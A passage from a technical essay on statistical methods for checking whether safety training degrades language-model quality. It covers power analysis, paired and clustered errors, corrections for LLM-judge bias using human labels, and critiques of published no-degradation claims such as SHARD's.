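Zhang and Fan then gave the versions 1,359 multiple-choice questions on computing, after checking that none closely matched the training data. The new version got 70.79% right and the production version 67.92%, a gap of 2.87 points. The new version alone was right on 124 questions, and the production version alone on 85. McNemar's test, which checks whether chance could explain such a split, gave p = 0.0084. The original model had scored 70.86%, so training lowered the new version's score by only 0.07 points and the production version's by about 3. On computer networks,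 the production version's score fell by 10.5 points.

With 122 decided pairs, the judge comparison had 80% power only if one version would win about 63% of them, 13 points above an even split. It had a 16% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The judge reversed its verdict on about 12% of pairs when one version was clearly better and on 15% to 22% when the two were close. Closer versions therefore left fewer decided pairs, although detecting a smaller difference requires more.

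Zhang and Fan published a table of the prompts needed for 80% power with an ordinary two-sided test. It measures gaps as a share of decided pairs, leaving out ties and reversals. Counting each of those as half a win instead brings the result closer to 50%:

distance of win rate from 50% = (1 − share undecided) × distance of decided share from 50%

The second column below makes this conversion for 20% undecided.

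| Share of decided pairs won | Win rate with 20% undecided | Prompts, none undecided | Prompts, 20% undecided | Prompts, 30% undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 62.0% | 90 | 113 | 129 |
| 60% | 58.0% | 199 | 249 | 285 |
| 55% | 54.0% | 786 | 983 | 1,123 |
| 53% | 52.4% | 2,189 | 2,737 | 3,128 |
| 52% | 51.6% | 4,927 | 6,159 | 7,039 |

A developer who wants to detect a 5-point change in the win rate and reads 983 from the third row would be using the figure for a 4-point change. The 13-point gap in the audit corresponds to about 11 points of win rate.

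### Does low power explain the tie?

The comparison was too small to reliably detect a gap of 2.87 points. Even a test using 144 of the multiple-choice questions, marked with an answer key, would have had only about a 14% chance of detecting it.

But low power can explain the tie only if one version's explanations were actually better. The judge compared written explanations, while the questions tested whether the model picked the right option. The two versions could have differed in knowledge and still written equally good explanations, in which case 10,000 prompts would also have ended in a tie. Another comparison from the project suggests that the two measures do differ. The judge preferred the production version to an early one by 87 to 39, although the version identified as production scored 0.7 points lower than the early one on the multiple-choice questions, a difference that was not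 significant. To find out whether the tie came from low power or from equally good explanations, the team could have run the judge on many more prompts, or asked it to compare written answers to the questions that had shown the gap.

Zhang and Fan call the new version "strictly Pareto-superior", meaning better in some respects and worse in none. The claim that it is worse in none relies on the 61–61 tie to show that its explanations were as good as the old version's. Their power analysis rules out using the tie this way, because the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

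The audit covers one model family, one subject and one judge. Its labels are also inconsistent. In one table, the production version is a model called "corr", but another table lists a comparison between the production version and "corr". The tie and the 2.87-point gap may therefore come from different pairs of models. The new version scored 2.1 to 3.7 points above all seven versions from the earlier rounds, so it probably did beat the production version on the questions. However, the p-value of 0.0084 applies only to the comparison with "corr".

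### Why power calculated from the result is uninformative

After a null result, a developer may be tempted to calculate the power the test had to detect the difference it observed. This adds nothing to the p-value. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows this for a closely related figure, the number of questions used divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power:

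ratio = (z ÷ 2.80)²

Here z is the observed difference divided by its standard error, which also determines the p-value. A result with p exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and any null result has less. Observed power is about 6% for the 49% win rate on 200 prompts. It is 5% for both a 61–61 split and a 61,000–61,000 split, even though the larger comparison is much more precise.

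Kotawala defends the ratio as a guide for choosing a benchmark's size, but agrees that it cannot show whether a particular ranking is right. To assess a finished comparison, the developer can calculate its power to detect a loss of a size chosen beforehand, as Zhang and Fan did for a 5-point loss, or check how large a loss the confidence interval still allows.

### Why both models should answer the same prompts

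If the two models answered different questions, a gap between their scores might only mean that one set was harder. Giving them the same questions removes much of this noise:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the models tend to do badly on the same questions, as two versions of one model usually do. Miller (2024) calls the improvement "free" in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to the statistics of model testing.

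A win rate already has this benefit, because each verdict compares two answers to the same prompt. For a measure such as mathematics accuracy, the developer has to keep both models' results for each question and analyse the differences. If the models are equally accurate overall, v in the sample-size formula is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right.

Singh calculated how much this reduces the number of questions needed to compare compressed models with their originals. On MMLU, the two versions typically differed on 14% of questions, so a 2-point margin required 2,164 questions. Treating the scores as independent would have required 7,727. GPQA, a harder test, needed only 749 because the versions differed on fewer than 5% of its questions. Singh's formula gives 80% power only for a non-inferiority test, although Singh presents the results as sample sizes for an equivalence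 test. An equivalence test with these sample sizes would have about 60% power, and would need roughly 3,000 MMLU questions to reach 80%.

Pairing saves fewer questions when the models are unrelated. Across 40 pairs from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically required a little under half as many questions as the unpaired one. Users of some standard calculators can easily halve the number again by mistake. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028. A user who takes the figure for one group from G*Power or R's "pwr" package and multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation gets 515, because the one-group figure leaves out the second model's variance.

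### What counts as one observation

All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Five rewordings of one question are not, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others. If prompts come in groups of k, and scores within a group have a correlation of c, the effective number is:

effective number = total prompts ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

A thousand prompts made from 200 topics, with five prompts each and a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 333 independent ones.

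Miller measured the effect on real tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. DROP is therefore about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, and accounting for the shared problems nearly doubled the standard error.

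The remedy is to calculate a clustered standard error, which treats each group as the unit, or to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because it asks each one in several wordings. In a safety-training comparison, the groups might be harmless and dangerous versions of one request, translations of a prompt, or turns from the same conversation.

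It is less obvious whether to treat broad subjects as groups. When Kotawala did so with the 14 subjects in the MMLU-Pro test, the test could not reliably separate six of nine pairs of neighbouring leaderboard positions, up from four. Grouping by subject suits a claim about subjects in general, but a developer reporting only on the subjects it deliberately chose can treat them as fixed.

**Repeated answers.** The developer can also have each model answer every prompt several times. This averages out the luck in a single answer, but the choice of prompts still matters. If K is the number of answers per prompt:

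variance of the average = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts ÷ K) ÷ n

In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions has a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points. Collecting ten answers per question from each model reduces it to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would reduce it to 4.2 points for the same total number of answers, so new prompts are the better choice unless they are hard to get.

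Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers to each question often helps a lot, because when models have similar scores, random variation in individual answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or averaging, by 8 points with either technique, and by 2 to 4 points with both. These results all come from answers marked right or wrong, so a judge's verdicts may behave differently.

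If safety training had changed nothing, every prompt would have an expected win rate of 50%, and extra answers to the same prompts would be as useful as extra prompts. The developer cannot assume this, because the test is meant to check whether training changed anything. The standard error should be calculated from each prompt's average score, as it is when the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders.

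Asking the judge about the same two answers again adds even less information. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had each judge compare the same pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 questions. This tests whether a judge is consistent on a question, but each judge's 1,450 verdicts still cover only 29 questions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites a study by Ayyagari that ran four judges ten times with randomness turned off. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls, so most of the repeated calls returned the same verdict.

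Different judges or instructions add more information. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the sources of error in a test that rated the safety of 141 answers. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, for nine times the cost. Increasing the wordings to five and repeating every call eight times cut it by only a further 5%, for 120 times the original cost.

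The usual 95% interval ignores the error from choosing one judge, so it contains the true value less often as the sample grows. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included the other sources of error. The problem may be smaller when comparing a model before and after safety training, because a judge that is strict with one version is probably strict with the other, but judges can still disagree about which version's answer is better.

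Judges from the same company do not count as fully separate observations either. *JudgeSense* tested 25 judges from six providers and grouped them by the company that trained them, because related models may share training data and methods. Two of its four claims no longer held under this stricter calculation.

### When only a small sample is available

The usual confidence interval assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which can be a poor approximation in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated results. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The clustered version of the interval also failed when there was little data.

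The problem is worst for rates near 0% or 100%, so it affects refusal rates more than win rates near 50%. If a model refuses none of 50 harmless requests, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 7%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran similar simulations to choose methods for 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores many times, were too narrow in nearly every setting. For paired right-or-wrong results, the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

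Better intervals describe the uncertainty more accurately, but they can't make up for having too few prompts. With 100 prompts and 20% ties, the 90% interval for the win rate extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so a model whose quality had not dropped would pass a test with a 5-point margin only about 30% of the time.

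## Correct the judge with human labels

People can label only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts at reasonable cost. An AI judge can label far more, but its win rate may be wrong no matter how many it labels. A developer can have people label a random sample of the prompts, measure how the judge's verdicts differ from theirs, and use the difference to correct the judge's win rate on the rest.

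Suppose a judge compares the baseline and safety-trained models on 11,000 prompts, with no ties, and people label a random 1,000 of them. On the other 10,000, the judge prefers the safety-trained model exactly half the time. The 90% interval runs from 49.2% to 50.8%, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of only 1 point. The labelled prompts look different:

| | Judge prefers safety-trained | Judge prefers baseline | Total |
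|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer safety-trained | 351 | 99 | 450 |
| People prefer baseline | 154 | 396 | 550 |
| Total | 505 | 495 | 1,000 |

On these prompts the safety-trained model's win rate is 50.5% according to the judge but 45% according to people.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. It needs two accuracy rates:

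- q₁, how often the judge is right when people prefer the safety-trained answer (351 ÷ 450, or 78%)
- q₀, how often it is right when people prefer the baseline answer (396 ÷ 550, or 72%)

If w is the win rate people would give over all the prompts, the judge's win rate p should be:

p = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for w gives the correction:

w = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the example, w is (0.50 + 0.72 − 1) ÷ 0.50, or 44%. The judge missed this 6-point loss because its mistakes halved the measured loss to 3 points and its bias towards the safety-trained model cancelled the remaining 3.

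The uncertainty comes from the judge's verdicts and from both accuracy rates. With N prompts that only the judge saw, and L₁ and L₀ labelled prompts of the two kinds:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ N + w² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ L₁ + (1 − w)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ L₀] ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

The last term makes this method fragile. A judge that guesses has q₁ + q₀ − 1 = 0, and the interval becomes extremely wide as a judge gets closer to guessing. Here the standard error is 2.9 points. If the judge can declare ties, the method needs error rates for all three kinds of verdict.

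### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the error rates. It adds the average gap between people and the judge on the labelled prompts to the judge's average on the others:

w = judge's average on N prompts + average of (human − judge) on L labelled prompts

In the example this is 50.0% + (45.0% − 50.5%), or 44.5%. Ties can simply count as half. The variance is:

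variance of judge's scores ÷ N + variance of (human − judge) ÷ L

The standard error is 1.66 points, slightly worse than the 1.57 points from averaging the 1,000 human labels and ignoring the judge. A tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by using only as much of the judge's information as is helpful:

w = human average on L + λ × (judge's average on N − judge's average on L)

λ = covariance of human and judge scores ÷ [(1 + L ÷ N) × variance of judge's scores]

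If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's, λ is 0 and only the human average remains. Here λ is 0.45 and the corrected win rate is 44.8%. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores, the variance is:

(variance of human scores ÷ L) × (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (N + L))

The table compares the methods. The last column assumes that people labelled only 100 prompts and gave the same proportions of verdicts.

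| Method | Win rate | 90% interval, 1,000 labels | 90% interval, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 50.0% | 49.2% to 50.8% | 49.2% to 50.8% |
| Human labels alone | 45.0% | 42.4% to 47.6% | 36.8% to 53.2% |
| Error-rate correction | 44.0% | 39.2% to 48.8% | 29.6% to 58.4% |
| Prediction-powered | 44.5% | 41.8% to 47.2% | 36.2% to 52.8% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 44.8% | 42.5% to 47.1% | 37.6% to 51.9% |

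With 1,000 human labels, every method that uses them detects a loss in quality, and the model fails a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. With 100 labels, the intervals are too wide to show whether quality fell, but they are still better than the judge's narrow interval around the wrong number.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with two possible verdicts and a large sample, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the error-rate correction, and that its tuned version is as precise as possible. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used a random tenth as the labelled set. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned version and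 76 to 96 points for the error-rate correction. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the judge's uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions.

### The factor-of-two limit

Collecting 10,000 verdicts from the judge costs little, but they often cannot replace most of the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

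The proof covers tests in which each answer is either right or wrong. It begins by showing that no unbiased method can achieve a lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is therefore worth at most this many ordinary labels:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge helps little. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer would agree with the true labels 90% of the time but provide no information. A more useful judge with the same agreement rate might reject all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Half of its rejections would be mistakes, so people would still have to check them. Its ρ² is 0.44, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

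Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice. On MMLU, they marked one model's answers using another's as the key. The value of a label stayed below two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench. Using the probability a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, raised the value slightly. It then just exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

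The limit assumes that people label a random sample and that judging is about as hard as answering. When judging is much easier, the judge can save more human labels. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

A win rate near 50% does not meet the condition for the factor-of-two limit, because even a mediocre judge agrees with people more than half the time. The general formula still applies. If the judge is equally accurate whichever answer people prefer, ρ² is (2q − 1)² at a win rate of 50%, where q is its accuracy:

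| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels saved | Value of each label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 85% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 81% | 5.3 |

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences in a set of Chatbot Arena votes, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 13%. For a 5-point margin with no ties, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time cuts that number from 618 to about 464.

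The error-rate correction needs an even better judge. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, at a win rate of 50%, the correction beats a plain average of the human labels only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends the calculation to judges that score each answer separately. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and judge score differences, where each difference is between the two models' answers to the same prompt. A developer can calculate this share from a small pilot to see whether the judge is worth including.

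### Labels from one model may not suit the other

One advantage of the error-rate correction is that it needs only the judge's accuracy rates to stay the same between comparisons, as Lee and colleagues show. Suppose the developer reuses labels from an earlier comparison in which people gave one model a win rate of 60%. With the accuracy rates above, the judge would have given it 58%. Prediction-powered inference would add that 2-point gap to the judge's 50% in the new comparison and give 52%, while the error-rate correction would still give 44%.

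Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates are measured on one model and reused for another model whose rates differ. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions. A judge read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

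On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, these were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates from Qwen, used for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

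The shared correction made the judge's mistake much worse, and its interval was still well below zero. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction counted many of the judge's false rejections as Gemma's errors. The tuned method got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size.

When both models share error rates, the formula for their difference becomes:

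difference in accuracy = difference in judge's scores ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Any difference in how the judge treats the two models therefore grows along with the real one.

Safety training can easily cause such a difference because it changes what a bad answer looks like. Suppose 80% of the baseline model's answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. After safety training, only 76% of the answers are good. The judge still accepts 90% of the good ones, but it now accepts 60% of the bad ones because many of them are polite refusals. It therefore approves 80% of the baseline's answers and 82.8% of the safety-trained model's, an apparent gain of 2.8 points when quality has fallen by 4. Correcting both scores with the baseline's error rates increases the apparent gain to 5.6 points. Pasch found that GPT-4o was much more lenient than users towards ethical refusals,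 which makes the example realistic.

Comparing the two models' answers directly avoids the problem only if people label pairs of answers from these same two models. Labels from an earlier round of safety training may reflect how the judge performed on different kinds of answers.

Fiedler recommends measuring q₁ + q₀ − 1, known as Youden's J, separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference rules out sharing the labels, but a small one does not make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. J also stays the same if the judge becomes more lenient towards good and bad answers by the same amount, even though that would bias the comparison. The developer should therefore also compare each of q₁ and q₀ between the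 models.

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tries to rank a new model without human labels for that model. The method learns from older models how each judge differs from human preferences, using features such as answer length and formatting. Using this method after safety training would be risky, because the older answers may include nothing similar to a new kind of refusal.

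When the budget for human labels is limited, it is better to label a larger share of the prompts where the models' behaviour changed than of the rest. If the developer samples new refusals at five times the usual rate, each of those labels should count one-fifth as much in the average. Without that weighting, new refusals would count too much in the corrected win rate.

### Alternatives when labels are scarce

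Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the pass mark instead of the result. Their test checks whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, so it suits a separate limit on ruined answers. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 80% of ruined answers and 10% of good ones. A model exactly at the limit would have this share of its answers flagged:

10% × 80% + 90% × 10% = 17%

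The test then lowers the pass mark to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If people labelled 50 ruined and 450 good answers, and the judge alone assessed 10,000 more, the model would pass only if the judge flagged fewer than about 14.6% of those 10,000. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the pass mark would be about 16.4%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from having only 500 labels.

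In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, prediction-powered tests were usually better at passing models that should pass. *Noisy but Valid* has the advantage of showing which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem. It also warns against using the same labels to choose a judge and later correct it, because the chosen judge may have done well on those prompts partly by luck.

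*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a range, by default a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This prevents a small sample from producing absurd error rates, but adds some bias when the true error rate lies outside the range. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when the method treated prompts separately according to the judge's confidence.

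The limit proved by Dorner and colleagues does not apply to this method, because the method accepts some bias. That bias also makes it less suitable for a non-inferiority test, where a small shift towards "no loss" could let a bad model pass. The method is more useful for getting a best estimate from few labels, unless simulations show that its intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

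### Can a judge replace a human labeller?

Some tests check whether a model can replace a person on a labelling task. Omar and colleagues' ALTRA-TEST repeatedly samples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label to measure how much agreement falls. Two older tests require the same people to label every item, but 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used did not meet this requirement.

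The researchers tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

A judge that passes the test can still miss a small difference between two models. The judge in the worked example agreed with people on 747 of 1,000 prompts. If two people agreed with each other about as often, it could pass as a typical labeller, even though it missed a loss of 5 or 6 points. The test's margin applies to agreement on individual items, so a judge can pass while making more of its mistakes in one model's favour. The same judge also has the same bias on all 10,000 prompts, whereas a hundred different people would probably lean in different directions.

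A pass on the baseline model's answers also does not cover the safety-trained model's refusals.

### How good are the human labels?

All these corrections move the judge's win rate towards the labellers' win rate, which includes the labellers' mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements, and Feng and colleagues list human disagreement as an unsolved problem for subjective tasks.

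Mistakes in human labels can make a loss look smaller, even after a perfect correction for the judge's errors. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people agreed with one another on 81% of votes. If their disagreements were all independent mistakes, each person would be right about 89% of the time, and a true loss of 5 points would appear as 3.9. With a majority vote of three people, it would appear as 4.7. Some disagreement is a matter of taste, so there is no mistake to remove, and the win rate describes how many people prefer each model.

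Mistakes that people share are harder to find, because they produce agreement. Two labellers without medical training may both prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose. Omar and colleagues measure label quality by agreement and recommend their test only when that agreement is clearly above chance, but agreement cannot reveal this kind of error.

The developer should therefore choose labellers to suit the claim. Ordinary users can say whether everyday answers are still helpful, but virologists should compare answers about viruses. For mathematics and code, the developer should use an answer key or a working test wherever possible. For claims about users of a particular language or background, people from that group should do the labelling. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group, because a model can match the labellers overall but not a smaller group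 among them.

The labellers should not know which model wrote which answer or what the judge decided, and the order of the answers should vary. They also need the same instructions as the judge, particularly on refusals of harmless requests. At least two people should label each prompt independently. If they disagree, the developer can average their verdicts or ask a third person, but should not discard the prompt. People often disagree on prompts where the two answers are close in quality, and leaving those prompts out would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

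Expert labels can be expensive, and *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, gives clinical writing as an example. The paper proposes seven ways to choose which items experts should label, and the best improved the precision of its measure of judge–human agreement by up to 41% over random selection. A developer who uses such a method to correct a win rate needs to record each prompt's chance of selection to weight the labels properly.

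## Assess a published claim of no degradation

Readers of a published claim rarely have the models' answers or the judge's individual verdicts, but they can often use the numbers in the paper to work out how large a loss the data could have hidden. Sometimes those numbers show a loss that went unnoticed.

### A reading procedure

1. Copy out the claim word for word, and note the models, prompts and measure behind it.
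2. Work out the interval from the wins, losses and number of prompts.
3. Look for a margin that the authors set before the test. If there is none, choose one before checking whether the model passes.
4. Find out whether anyone tested the judge on pairs with a known loss.
5. Check whether the judge saw both answer orders, and how ties counted.
6. Ask how many of the prompts could have revealed the loss.
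7. Write down the strongest conclusion that the evidence still supports.

For step 2, suppose a table gives the shares of wins (W) and losses (L) among n prompts, and the rest are ties. With each tie counted as half a win, the uncertainty in the win rate is:

standard error = √([W + L − (W − L)²] ÷ 4n)

Many papers instead compare each model with a fixed opponent and report two win rates. The exact interval for the difference depends on how often the two models' results differed on the same prompt, which papers seldom publish. A cautious reader can treat the win rates as independent and estimate the standard error of the difference as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which usually overstates the uncertainty.

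For step 3, a reader who has already seen the result can use the smallest loss that the data rule out. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) takes a more formal approach, replacing the p-values in the two one-sided tests with e-values, a continuous measure of evidence. The reader can also base the margin on something outside the result. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a model can replace a human annotator, uses a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variation among annotators.

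For step 4, papers often report that other judges agreed with theirs. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that three other judges each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on more than 97% of 500 sampled prompts. This agreement does not show that any of the judges could detect a small loss in quality. They also all used the same instructions, so any fault in the instructions would affect them all.

The spread of a judge's scores is also worth checking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and its lists of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone reading only the explanations would not have noticed a problem. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread.

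### How much a null result should change one's mind

A null result is evidence against a loss only if it would have been less likely had the loss been real. At the usual 5% threshold, the comparison is:

ratio = chance of a null result if the loss is real ÷ chance if there is none = (1 − power) ÷ 0.95

Multiplying the odds of a loss by this ratio gives the new odds. The hypothetical 200-prompt test had about 17% power to detect a loss of 3.4 points, so the ratio is 0.83 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.87. A reader who started with a 50% probability of such a loss would lower it only to about 47%. With about 2,600 prompts, the power would be 95% and the probability would fall to about 5%.

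| Power to detect the loss | Ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.87 | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 17% |

The last column is for a reader who had good reason to expect a loss of quality, perhaps because similar training had caused one before. Even a null result from a test with 80% power leaves that reader close to undecided.

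The calculation assumes an unbiased judge. Suppose instead that the judge gives the safety-trained model's new formatting a 4-point bonus. If training caused a 4-point loss, the two cancel and a null result is 95% likely. If training caused no loss, the bonus should show up as a gain, and with 1,000 prompts and no ties the chance of a null result is only about 28%. A null result is then 3.3 times as likely with the loss as without it, so a reader who knew about the bonus should raise the probability of a loss from 50% to 77%.

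Calling a result "null" also leaves out information. In the 200-prompt test, 46% and 54% would both be null results, although 46% is much more consistent with a loss of quality than 54% is.

### SHARD: what near-universal ties mean

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer sensitive requests more helpfully without making them less safe. Their claim is therefore about lost safety rather than lost quality, but the same reasoning applies. In their method, a model rewrites a sensitive request in a safer form, improves its original answer accordingly, and is then trained on the improved answers. For comparison, they also trained a version of the models, called HHTUNE, on 6,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences.

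Gemma 4 31B compared each HHTUNE model's answers with the original model's and picked the more harmful answer or declared a tie. At least 94% of verdicts were ties for each of the seven models. The paper concludes that HHTUNE "does not degrade safety relative to the original model".

The least favourable result was for Mistral 7B, which won 2.5% of comparisons, lost 3.1% and tied the rest, for a win rate of 49.7% with ties counted as half a win. The table does not give the number of prompts. A fifth of the two prompt sets was held back for testing, which would be about 840 prompts, but the percentages are also consistent with as few as 160. The 90% interval is 49.0% to 50.4% with 840 prompts and 48.2% to 51.2% with 160. Either interval would easily pass a test with a 5-point margin.

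The intervals are narrow because nearly every verdict was a tie, so the claim depends on whether those ties were correct. In the paper's check of the judge, people and the judge compared the same 50 pairs of original and SHARD answers. The judge matched the human majority on 81.6% of the harmlessness comparisons, which is consistent with 40 matches among 49 pairs that had a majority. At the tie rates in the main results, the judge would have called all but one or two of these pairs ties. Most of the nine disagreements were therefore probably pairs where most people preferred one answer and the judge called a tie.

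Two further judges agreed with Gemma on 94.8% to 99.7% of harmlessness comparisons for four SHARD models. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because two judges that each declare ties 97% of the time would agree on about 94% of pairs even if their verdicts were unrelated.

So the claim about HHTUNE is unsupported, because the printed results could look much the same if safety had fallen slightly. It may still be true, since the training was light, a single pass with a very low learning rate, and for five of the seven models the judge, Gemma, rated the new answers safer more often than it rated them more harmful. A reader can fairly conclude that Gemma rated few answers more harmful after this training, at most 3.1% for any model.

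The paper has better evidence for SHARD itself. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that was not used in the training, rated between 91.5% and 100% of SHARD answers safe across six models. The paper also reports tests of SHARD models on deliberately harmful requests and on whether they still refused when they should. It does not report these extra tests for HHTUNE, although it acknowledges that ties alone cannot show that answers are safe in absolute terms.

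A different claim in the same paper does conflict with its own figures. Before any training, the authors applied the rewriting method directly and concluded that it "neither makes responses less safe nor introduces new harm". These are the judge's verdicts on the larger prompt set, which has 3,267 prompts:

| Model | Rewritten answer less harmful | Tie | Rewritten answer more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
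| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 90.6% | 8.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 0.6% | 97.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 97.5% | 1.8% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the judge rated about 124 answers more harmful and at most one less harmful, which chance cannot explain. The main text reports only the tie rates. The full split is in an appendix, which describes Mistral 7B's losses as small.

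By the measure they chose, the method made some models' answers more harmful, and they should have defended the size of that loss instead of reporting none. They may be right that the losses matter little. A judge could call a careful answer "more harmful" than a refusal only because the answer contains some information. On the most harmful prompts, Llama Guard rated 96.0% of Mistral 7B's SHARD answers safe, compared with 92.9% of its original ones.

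### DataFilter: differences put down to chance

DataFilter is a small model that removes malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data before the main model reads them. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had to show that the filter does not make ordinary answers worse. Although the filter is not a form of safety training, a claim that it preserves quality needs the same evidence.

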